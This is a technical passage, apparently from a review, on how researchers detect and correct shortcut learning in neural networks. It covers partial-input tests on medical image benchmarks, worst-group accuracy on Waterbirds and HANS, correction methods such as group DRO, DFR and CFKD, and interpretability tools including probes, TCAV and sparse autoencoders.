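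Suppose a model scores 60% with images and 45% without them on four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%. Without images, it keeps 75% of its raw accuracy but only (45 − 25) / (60 − 25), or 57%, of its accuracy above chance. The difference is larger for yes-or-no questions, where guessing scores 50%. A model that scores 80% with images and 60% without them also keeps 75% of its raw accuracy, but only 33% of its accuracy above chance.

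Asadi and colleagues stress that, for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that images added. This is almost guaranteed on yes-or-no questions, because guessing gives 50% accuracy and leaves at most 50 percentage points for images to add. One of their six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted entirely of such questions in their test.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, withheld different parts of 7,706 questions from six medical benchmarks and averaged the results over 13 configurations of open-weight MedGemma and Qwen models. The table applies the correction to these results and to Gu and colleagues' results for GPT-5.

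| Models and questions | Input kept | Full accuracy | Partial accuracy | Chance | Simple ratio | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, JAMA | Text and options | 86.6% | 82.9% | 25% | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5, NEJM | Text and options | 80.9% | 67.6% | 20% | 84% | 78% |
| GPT-5, 175 NEJM questions that need the image | Text and options | 66.3% | 37.7% | 20% | 57% | 38% |
| 13 open configurations, six benchmarks | Text and options | 62.63% | 53.96% | 22.13% | 86% | 79% |
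| The same | Image and options | 62.63% | 43.84% | 22.13% | 70% | 54% |
| The same | Options only | 62.63% | 29.71% | 22.13% | 47% | 19% |

The correction barely changes the JAMA result, where both scores are far above chance. It matters much more for the options-only test. Models keep nearly half of their accuracy when they see only the options, but that figure is misleading because guessing alone would produce most of the remaining accuracy.

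### Clues in the answer options

Even so, the options alone contain some information about the correct answer. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that some models scored above 50% on four-option medical exam items with the question hidden.

Wang and colleagues looked for the responsible cues by editing the wording. One cue is length. In MedThinkVQA, one of their benchmarks, the right answer was the single longest option in 38.5% of questions, about twice the rate expected by chance. They had GPT-5.4 lengthen wrong options in 306 questions from three benchmarks. In another 101 questions, it reworded wrong options made implausible by words such as "always" or "never". In a third set of 101, it edited the options so that phrases about location, direction or range no longer set the right answer apart.

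These edits lowered average accuracy across 17 model configurations by 6.58, 3.50 and 4.77 percentage points respectively. The losses were measured only on questions chosen because they contained the cue. Even if the loss from the length edits applied to all 1,664 questions in which the right answer was the single longest option, accuracy over the whole collection would fall by only about 1.4 points.

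The models chose the lengthened wrong options 9.47 points more often and the other wrong options 2.87 points less often. This shift towards the edited text suggests that the questions had not simply become harder, though lengthening may also have made some options more plausible. When Wang and colleagues instead shortened the right answer and showed the models only the options, the models chose it 6.79 points less often.

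The strongest model tested, GPT-5.4, lost 1.8, 1.4 and 0.5 points from the three edits, and none of these losses was clearly different from zero. It still scored 32.1% when given only the options, so it must have used other information in them.

Gu and colleagues also shuffled the answer options on the 175 NEJM questions. GPT-5's text-only accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, a drop of ten questions, which they attribute partly to learned answer positions. With images, the same shuffle raised accuracy by eight questions, which they accept may be random variation. The ten-question drop is therefore also weak evidence that the model relies on answer positions.

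Replacing the wrong options had a clearer effect. As the researchers replaced more of them with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell steadily, reaching 20.0%, exactly chance, when they replaced all four. With images, accuracy rose to 90.9% because the unrelated options were easy to rule out. Without images, GPT-5 had apparently relied on how the original options fitted together, or had recognised the set from its training data. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

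The instructions also affect how much a partial-input test reveals. Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. On three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 scored lower under this instruction than when Asadi and colleagues left out the image without comment. They suggest that a model that proceeds as if it had an image uses patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. This explanation is speculative, because the comparison covers one model and the instruction may have changed its behaviour in other ways. But the lower scores mean that asking for a guess can underestimate how well a model can do on a benchmark without the images.

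### Whether a model uses the image it has

If a model answers correctly without the image, the other information is sufficient, but the model may still rely on the image when it is available. Suppose an X-ray and a patient's history both point to pneumonia. One model never uses the X-ray, while another relies on it when it is available and uses the history when it isn't. Both models give the right answer with and without the X-ray, so a partial-input test can't distinguish them.

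Wang and colleagues found this kind of overlap. Adding the image raised average accuracy by 14.1 points when the models had only the answer options, but by 8.7 points when they already had the question text. For GPT-5.4, the gains were 20.2 and 11.7 points. The text already supplied some of the useful information the models could get from the images, so the loss from removing an image understates how much a model can learn from it.

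Total accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, tests models including GPT-5 and Grok 4.20 with and without the images. It separately counts the questions a model gets right only with the image and those it gets right only without it. If removing images turns 15 right answers in 100 into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy falls by only 5 points, even though at least 25 answers changed.

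A large drop doesn't prove that a model reads images properly, either. GPT-4o's drop on the 175 questions came largely from declining to answer. A model that identified the hospital from the X-ray, like the pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues, would also lose accuracy without the image.

A more informative test keeps the same question and replaces the image with one that should change the answer. *PSF-Med* (2026) gave models another patient's X-ray, and MedGemma-4B changed its answer on 28.4% of questions about whether a finding was present. This rate is hard to interpret because the right answer is often the same for both patients.

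*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) avoids this problem by swapping in an image from a patient for whom the correct answer is the opposite. It tested eight open-weight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. One system answered "yes" whatever the image was, and another changed its answers, but not in a way that matched the correct ones. Four used the image, but when the swap reversed the correct answer, they still repeated about half of the answers that had been right before. A medical model given only the question scored 55.3%, which was higher than the scores of two systems given the X-ray.

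Gu and colleagues made a similar swap in 40 NEJM questions, using images that matched one of the wrong options. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% with the original images to 51.7% with the new ones, which they interpret as a failure to integrate image and text. But the result also shows that GPT-5 used the images. If it had ignored them, it would have repeated its old answers, at most 16.7% of which could match the new correct ones. It must therefore have switched to the new correct answer in at least 35% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

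When image and text conflict, models tend to follow the text. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), adding misleading text lowered every tested model's accuracy to below chance, between 17% and 34%. Replacing the image changed most models' accuracy only slightly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 67% and 68% from the image alone, where chance was 50%, so they could extract some information from the images, but the misleading text overrode it.

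### Removing the questions that give themselves away

One remedy is to delete the questions that models can answer without the evidence. B-Clean, a method from Asadi and colleagues, runs several models without images and deletes every question that at least one model gets right. With three models, this left between 23% and 26% of the questions in three benchmarks.

Many of those deletions may be due to luck. If three models guess independently among five options, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − (4/5)³, or 49%. With four options, it is 58%. B-Clean would therefore delete about half the questions in a benchmark whose text contained no clues to the answers, though fewer if the models tended to make the same guesses. MicroVQA, a five-option benchmark about microscope images, lost 77% of its questions.

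B-Clean kept only MicroVQA questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image. On these questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing and the 61.5% it scored on the full benchmark. It may often have repeated the same wrong answer with the image as without it. Asadi and colleagues warn that these scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

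Wang and colleagues filtered 4,432 candidate questions into a benchmark of 1,000, also called MedQA-MM. They selected questions partly for difficulty and dependence on the image, and repaired or removed those with suspected shortcuts. Text-only accuracy fell to 5.21%, which they present as evidence that shortcuts for answering without the image are much weaker.

But guessing would score at least 20% on the source benchmarks, so a lack of clues in the text can't by itself explain a score of 5.21%. Some models may have declined to answer, or the selection may have favoured questions whose text leads models to a wrong answer. As an extreme example of selection, suppose a model guesses on 1,000 five-option questions whose text contains no clues, and gets 200 right. Deleting those leaves 800 questions on which its recorded answers score 0%. A new round of guesses would still score about 20%, and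 the remaining questions need the image no more than the deleted ones did. A fair check would use models that weren't involved in the selection and that make different errors from the models that were.

Selecting questions that models get wrong can also raise the share of faulty questions. Models given the full input scored only 26.59% on the filtered benchmark. Medical experts examined 70 errors and attributed 29 to problems with the question or its data, more than to any other cause.

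Gururangan and colleagues had warned in 2018 that filtering can create new clues. If someone deletes all the contradictions that contain the word "no", the word appears only in the other two classes and becomes a sign that a hypothesis is not a contradiction. Filtering can also remove valid examples, such as those that test whether a model knows that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the clues across the labels instead, so that a word such as "no" would be equally common in every class.

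## Breaking the correlation in the test data

Researchers can also leave the inputs complete and choose test examples in which the cue no longer predicts the answer. They sort the test data into groups by correct answer and by whether the cue is present, then compute the accuracy in each group. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of these figures:

worst-group accuracy = min over (y, a) of the accuracy on examples with correct answer y and cue value a

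In the invented set of 1,000 X-rays, the illness and the hospital tag define four groups. If the mistakes of the lung rule are spread evenly, the results are:

| Group | Images | Tag rule | Lung rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, with tag | 450 | 100% | 85% |
| Ill, without tag | 50 | 0% | 85% |
| Healthy, with tag | 50 | 0% | 85% |
| Healthy, without tag | 450 | 100% | 85% |
| All images | 1,000 | 90% | 85% |

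The tag rule has the best average accuracy but a worst-group accuracy of zero. The two groups in which it fails make up only a tenth of the images, so they have little effect on the average.

Accuracy on the worst group matters because another hospital may have a different mix of groups. Overall accuracy there is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it can't be lower than the worst one. This holds only if the images within each group stay the same, and a new scanner could change them.

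Worst-group accuracy is also a noisy measure, since the groups that matter most are usually the smallest. In a group of 50 images with a true accuracy of 85%, the estimate will often be wrong by 5 percentage points. The lowest of several noisy estimates also tends to be too low. A low score doesn't prove that the model relies on the cue, because a group can be difficult for another reason.

### Waterbirds

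The best-known dataset for this test is Waterbirds, introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds in front of a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test data, half the birds of each type are on each background, so there are enough birds on the unusual background to measure accuracy on them.

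A ResNet-50 with ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, although its average accuracy was 97.3% with each group weighted by its share of the training data. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions. *Navigating Shortcuts* notes that large models can memorise such exceptions instead of learning the relevant feature. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training early, worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%, close to the zero that a model using only the background would score. Worst-group accuracy therefore depends heavily on the training procedure, even with the same data and architecture.

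Sagawa and colleagues also tested a correction called group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation. Instead of the average error over all examples, it minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over models f: max over groups g of the average loss of f on group g

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. It also fails if the network memorises the training data, because then no group has any training error left to reduce. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% at that point. With early stopping, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 88.3% on CelebA and 86.0% on Waterbirds, where its average accuracy was 93.2%.

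Scores on Waterbirds have since risen only slightly. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports worst-group accuracies of about 90–91% for the best methods, compared with 69.1% for ordinary training. Some of these methods don't use group labels, which is a larger advance than the few extra points.

### HANS

For language inference, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS around three shortcuts. The broadest is to assume that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its words. This gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". The two narrower shortcuts are to assume that a premise implies any unbroken sequence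 of its words, or any complete clause or phrase within it.

These shortcuts mostly work on MNLI, the usual training set, which has 2,158 examples that fit the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. HANS has equal numbers of both. For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. They chose the vocabulary to keep every sentence plausible, and used only verbs common enough in MNLI for a model to have learned their grammar.

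"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested whether four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, relied on shortcuts such as assuming that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its words. All four almost always answered that the premise implied the hypothesis. Their accuracy was therefore nearly perfect where the shortcuts gave the right answer, but mostly below 10% where they gave the wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Among the cases where the word-overlap shortcut fails, BERT got 39% right on one type and 0% on another, in which the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

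People's answers suggest that the exceptions aren't simply harder than the other examples. Crowd workers found HANS difficult, with an average accuracy of 76%, but they did about equally well where the premise implied the hypothesis (75%) and where it didn't (77%). Almost all of the models' errors were on examples where it didn't.

BERT still fails this test after ordinary training. Ravuru and Srivastava report that it scored 52.4% on HANS overall and 9.5% on the word-overlap exceptions. When they used the cues that UNMASK found to correct the training, these scores rose to 63.8% and 54.3%, while accuracy on MNLI fell by about one point. The score on the exceptions after this correction had a standard deviation of 19 points across training runs. BERT dates from 2018, so these results don't indicate how current large language models would do.

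### Finding groups without labels

All these tests require someone to have identified and labeled the cue. If nobody has, one approach is to train an ordinary model and examine its errors. The Just Train Twice (JTT) method treats the examples this first model gets wrong as likely exceptions to a cue and gives them more weight when training a second model.

JTT assumes that the first model relies on the cue and that most of its errors result from this. Both assumptions hold for the tag rule, because its errors are exactly the 100 exceptions. But if 5% of the diagnoses in every group were recorded wrongly, the tag rule would appear to make 140 errors. Of these, 45 would be recording mistakes, which the second model would be trained to repeat. A first model that has memorised its training data, like the one on Waterbirds, makes no training errors for JTT to use.

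These methods may also need group labels after all. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification (2026)* lists JTT among the methods that use group labels in the validation data, the held-out examples developers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. JTT's published worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 86.7% with these labels. When Gourabathina and colleagues ran it without them, it scored 71.2%, only slightly better than ordinary training. On GRACE, a registry of heart patients, it scored 67.2%, while ordinary training scored 93.3%.

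Another approach is to cluster the model's internal activations, as GEORGE does, or its heatmaps, as SpRAy does. Clustering can fail when examples with and without the cue don't form separate clusters, or when the rarer kind is too rare to form one. Delzer and Bender ran into such failures when they used SpRAy to label groups. In one set of faces, 10 of the 500 people who weren't smiling had the cue, a bold watermark. SpRAy assigned 30 images to the group of non-smiling people with the watermark, but only 6 belonged there. In a set of tissue images, it grouped some pictures by a black bar across them instead of by the hospital's colour cast.

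An incomplete list of groups can also be harmful. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that there is always at least one group for which, if group DRO omits it, either ordinary training was already the best solution for the remaining groups or some solution that is best for them does worse on the omitted group. They also tuned methods on GRACE using only age groups and tested them on combinations of age and sex. Ordinary training scored 91.1% on the worst combination, while eight of the correction methods scored below 60%. Most of the eight had scored close to 90% when tuned without group labels, so optimising for the wrong groups can apparently be worse than not using groups.

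### Correcting models with very few exceptions

Waterbirds has 56 training images in its smallest group and a balanced validation set. Delzer and Bender tested correction methods under harsher conditions, which they consider more typical of medicine. They used five image tasks:

- **Squares:** whether a small square is dark or bright. The cue is the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling:** whether a celebrity is smiling. The cue is how opaque an added watermark is.
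- **Blond:** whether a celebrity has blond hair. The cue is gender.
- **Camelyon17:** whether tissue contains cancer. The cue is the colour cast of the hospital's images.
- **Follicles:** how mature an ovarian follicle is. The cue is its size.

The first four tasks each had two versions, with 1,000 images per version. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the label in 98% of the images in each class, leaving two groups of exceptions, each with 8 training images and 2 validation images. In the asymmetric version, the cue appeared in half the images in one class and almost none in the other, so there was only one such small group. Follicles kept its natural correlation, and its smallest group had 117 of the 1,507 images.

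Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and tried five corrections. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group. Group DRO works as described above, but here they applied it to the trained network. P-ClArC finds a direction in the network's activations that represents the cue and removes it. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds edited images to the training data.

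The table gives the average of the four group accuracies, followed by the lowest of the four, in percent. All the methods except CFKD received the true group labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
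| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
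| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

The uncorrected network for symmetric Squares scored 97.5% on validation images with the same correlation as the training data, but close to chance on the balanced test set.

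CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets and the highest worst-group accuracy on four. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 63.4% over all nine, compared with 60.5% for RR-ClArC and 22.3% without correction.

CFKD did well because it creates the missing examples. An image generator edits each picture until the network changes its answer, and a teacher then judges the edited picture. If the correct answer has changed too, CFKD discards the picture. Otherwise, the edit has probably changed only the cue, so CFKD adds the picture to the training data with its original label. Most of the added pictures are exceptions to the correlation, so they weaken it. The other methods had to work with the same eight images per group. Those images were of little use to DFR and group DRO because the network had usually memorised them already.

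However, the comparison favours CFKD in one respect. Its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data, so CFKD benefited indirectly from exceptions that the other methods never received. DFR was at a disadvantage because its inventors recommend retraining on new images, and Delzer and Bender had no spare images. CFKD also failed to improve average group accuracy on asymmetric Camelyon17. The researchers couldn't find out why because they lacked the expertise to judge edited tissue images.

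The scarcity of exceptions also made it hard to choose between versions of a corrected model. With two validation images in a group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If 20 versions are each right on half of such images and their errors are independent, about five will get both images right and look perfect. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC have many settings to tune, so there are more chances to pick a lucky version. For P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, validation accuracy was highest when the cue was removed after the network's first layer, but on the test data removing it after the sixth worked best.

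Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with group labels from SpRAy, which were usable for only five of the nine datasets. On symmetric Squares, these labels were almost identical to the true ones, yet RR-ClArC's average group accuracy rose from 79.6% to 86.8%. This seven-point change suggests that smaller gaps in the table are not reliable evidence that one method is better than another.

### What a successful correction adds

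Low worst-group accuracy can mean that the model relied on the cue or that the group was just difficult. If a correction aimed at the cue raises the score, difficulty becomes a less likely explanation. On symmetric Squares, CFKD raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 88.3%, so the images must have contained enough information for the network to classify them.

The strength of this evidence depends on what else the correction changed. CFKD also adds training images, which could help by themselves. A good control would add the same number of images but keep the original correlation. Group DRO provides less specific evidence because it gives more weight to any group with high error, whatever the cause.

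Repairing a model with extra training data also risks replacing one shortcut with another, which may have happened to BERT in an experiment by McCoy and colleagues. They added 30,000 examples with the same structure as HANS to the training data, and most of their models then did very well on HANS. But when they left some sentence types out of the additions, BERT's results on those types were mixed. It got 0% right on passive sentences that did imply the hypothesis, probably because the additions still included passive sentences that didn't.

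A failed correction, however, is poor evidence that the model wasn't using the cue. Delzer and Bender plotted the symmetric Squares network's answers for every combination of square and background brightness, and found that the answers hardly depended on the square. Yet DFR improved the network's average group accuracy by only one point.

### Benchmarks that disagree

The correction method that works best on one dataset may do badly on another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods. DFR was the best on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark, and the methods' scores on the two datasets were negatively correlated. In the researchers' own runs, a different method came first on Waterbirds.

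They propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with others that pose a similar problem. To measure similarity, they train one model normally and another with extra weight on small groups, then compute

K = log [P(correct labels in the worst group | reweighted model) / P(correct labels in the worst group | ordinary model)]

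A high K means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot, so the cue accounts for much of the difficulty. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++. Waterbirds and NICO++ may therefore give conflicting results because poor results on NICO++ have little to do with a spurious cue. ImageNetBG, a benchmark of objects on varied backgrounds, met none of the three requirements. MNLI failed the third requirement when used as a benchmark for spurious cues, which wasn't its original purpose.

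Bell and colleagues advise developers to compute K for their own data and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. In six of eight trials, this selected a better method than choosing the one with the best average over all benchmarks. But the gains were at most 2.2 points, and one of the two losses was 3.6 points, so the average benefit was only about a third of a point. Computing K also requires group labels, so the advice doesn't help developers who haven't yet identified the cue.

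Newer results also differ between datasets. When Gourabathina and colleagues tested DFR without group labels, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.1% to 89.0% but lowered it on MNLI from 66.4% to 63.8%. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness (2025)* compares ways of choosing a smaller training set. Keeping the most difficult examples gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.6% on coloured digits, compared with 0% for random selection. On Waterbirds, it gave 31.9%, compared with 44.7% for random selection.

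## Looking for the cue inside the network

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next. If an X-ray model relies on a hospital's tag, some of its activations have to change when the tag does, so researchers can look for the cue there. But activations also carry information that has no effect on the answer, so finding the cue in them is not enough to show that the model relies on it.

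### Information a network has and information it uses

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from one layer's activations. To look for the tag, researchers record the activations h for X-rays with and without it, then choose weights w and a constant b so that

P(tag | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

is close to 1 for the tagged images and close to 0 for the others. The network itself stays the same. If the probe also works on held-out images, the layer contains information about the tag that a weighted sum can extract.

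The network may not use the information a probe finds. Suppose a layer has three activations. The first is 1 when the tag is present and 0 otherwise, the second is always 0, and the third measures a shadow on the lungs. The output is the sum of the second and third. A probe can identify the tag perfectly from the first activation, yet adding or removing the tag never changes the output. If the output were instead the sum of the first and third, the network would rely on the tag, but the probe's result would be the same.

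Researchers therefore also change the activations and run the rest of the network. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, uses a 2024 result from Makelov and colleagues to explain how this can mislead. In the example above, the sum of the first two activations also identifies the tag perfectly, because the second is always 0. If researchers take an X-ray without the tag and raise both activations equally until their sum is 1, as it is for a tagged X-ray, the activations go from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and the output rises by 0.5. It rises only because the edit switched on the second activation, which the tag never affects.

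The opposite mistake is also possible, since switching off one path may change nothing if the network carries the cue along two. Editing the tag on the X-ray avoids both problems, because the change reaches the output through the network's normal routes. Looking inside the network is most useful when a cue is hard to edit or when nobody has thought of it yet.

### Refitting the last layer

A network that misclassifies waterbirds in forests may never have learned to recognise the birds, or it may recognise them but base its prediction on the forest. To find out which, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds and tested each network on ordinary images and on images with the background replaced by plain grey.

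| Training images | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained only on images whose background matched the bird, yet it recognised birds on a grey background about as well as the network trained on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for each class is roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Suppose the network answers "waterbird" when the total is positive and "landbird" when it is negative. If a waterbird contributes 2 and a forest background contributes −3, the total is −1 and the network answers "landbird". On a grey background, only the bird's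 2 points count, so the network answers "waterbird".

The network in the last row trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned from Waterbirds that forests go with landbirds. It still scored only 75.2% on ordinary images, about the same as the network trained with the 95% correlation. Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently confuse a network that had no chance to learn the shortcut in training, so low worst-group accuracy is not enough to show that a network learned it.

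All four networks had also started from weights trained on ImageNet, which may be why they could recognise birds so well. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment on networks without this pretraining. They used paired pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, whose networks relied on a handwritten digit and ignored the photograph beside it. When the digit always matched the label, the new networks' predictions also followed it completely, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%.

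Blacking out the digit was an unreliable test here, because an empty space looks more like a 1 than a 0. The researchers instead used balanced data to train a probe to identify the other picture from the activations that feed the last layer. When that picture was an item of clothing or a second digit, the probe was highly accurate, even for networks trained on images in which the digit was always right. For cars and trucks, the hardest case, the probe worked well only if the digit had been wrong in at least 1% of the training images. Shah's finding thus holds when the correlation is perfect and the pictures are difficult, but a few exceptions were enough for the networks to learn the neglected feature.

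Deep feature reweighting, the correction that did poorly in Delzer and Bender's comparison, replaces the network's last layer with such a probe. In most classifiers, the last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of activations, and the method refits only those weights on data in which the cue doesn't predict the label. Any improvement must come from information the earlier layers had already extracted. The gain of about 20 points that Gourabathina and colleagues measured on Waterbirds suggests that those layers had extracted most of the information needed to classify the images, but the original last layer gave it too little weight.

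A failure is harder to interpret. Refitting the last layer barely helped on Delzer and Bender's squares. The earlier layers may never have extracted the square's brightness, or eight images per group may have been too few to find the right weights.

### Concept vectors

The weights of a probe define a direction in activation space. This direction, scaled to length 1, is a *concept vector*. Moving activations along it makes them more like those of inputs that contain the concept. Been Kim and colleagues used such vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) to test whether a concept affects a network's predictions, a method they called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The concept doesn't have to be a label in the training data, because a set of example images is enough to define it.

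The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the example of a classifier that recognises doctors. A heatmap may highlight the person in a photograph without showing whether the person's gender affected the prediction, because gender has no particular location in the image. The same is true of a hospital's colour cast.

TCAV asks whether a small step along the concept vector v would raise the score for a class. If g(h) is the class score that the rest of the network computes from the activations h, the sensitivity for input x is the slope in that direction:

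S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the inputs in the class for which the slope is positive:

TCAV = number of inputs in the class with S(x) > 0 / number of inputs in the class

If a small step towards "man" raises the "doctor" score for 150 of 200 photographs of doctors, the TCAV score is 0.75.

This number means little without a comparison. Photographs of the same class often have similar slopes, so even a meaningless direction may raise the class score for most of them. Researchers therefore compute the same number for vectors made from random sets of images. They also recompute the concept vector several times with different comparison images. If a t-test finds no clear difference between the two sets of numbers, they discard the result. This guards against chance results, but only experiments with planted cues can show how often TCAV finds a real cue.

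The score is the fraction of slopes that are positive, whatever their size. A step that barely moves the prediction counts as much as one that reverses it, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that the concept accounts for three quarters of the prediction. If every picture used to define "hospital tag" comes from the same hospital, the vector may also represent that hospital's scanner. Someone also has to suspect that the model uses a concept before they can collect examples of it.

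### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers would like a list of everything a layer represents, so that they can find cues nobody suspects. Examining the layer's neurons (the individual numbers in its activations) often doesn't produce such a list, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) found that image networks only partly separate spurious features from other features, and that the degree of separation depends on the architecture.

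A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to untangle the activations. It rewrites them as

h = b + Σ fᵢ(h) vᵢ + ε

where each vᵢ is a direction, fᵢ(h) is how strongly unit i is active, b is a constant and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimises

‖ε‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ(h)|

so the autoencoder has to reproduce the activations accurately while keeping most units at zero. A larger λ leaves fewer units active. Some versions instead fix the number that may be active at once.

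In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a model that sorts news articles by topic. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model's layer had 768 activations, which the autoencoder rewrote using 8 of its 6,144 units. People work out what a unit stands for by reading the passages that activate it most. One unit responded to sports statistics, and the model correctly labelled most of the articles that activated it as "Sports".

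Nobody can read thousands of units this way, so Kerrigan and colleagues rank them by the predictions or errors that occur when they are active. For example, a user can find the units most often active when the model mistakes a science article for a business one. For a strong shortcut, ranking by predictions is likely to be more useful, because a cue that still works in the held-out data produces few errors there. Either ranking shows only that a unit's activity and a prediction occur together.

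### Switching off the units that carry gender

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, went on to change the units. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using short professional biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Group DRO would have had no examples of female professors or male nurses, and Just Train Twice would have had no informative errors to learn from.

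The classifier used activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model. To repair it, the researchers followed a procedure called SHIFT:

1. They estimated how much each autoencoder unit contributed to the classifier's accuracy on the training data, defined as the rise in error if that unit were set to zero. A ten-step version of integrated gradients spared them from switching off every unit separately. This left 67 units.
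2. They read passages from a large general text collection that activated each of the 67, and judged whether the unit was relevant to profession. They decided that 55 were not, including some that promoted feminine words in biographies of women.
3. They set those 55 units to zero.
4. Optionally, they trained the classifier again on the same biased data, with the units still off.

They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The middle column of the table gives the share of answers that match the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50%.

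| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 units off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 units off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 units off, chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
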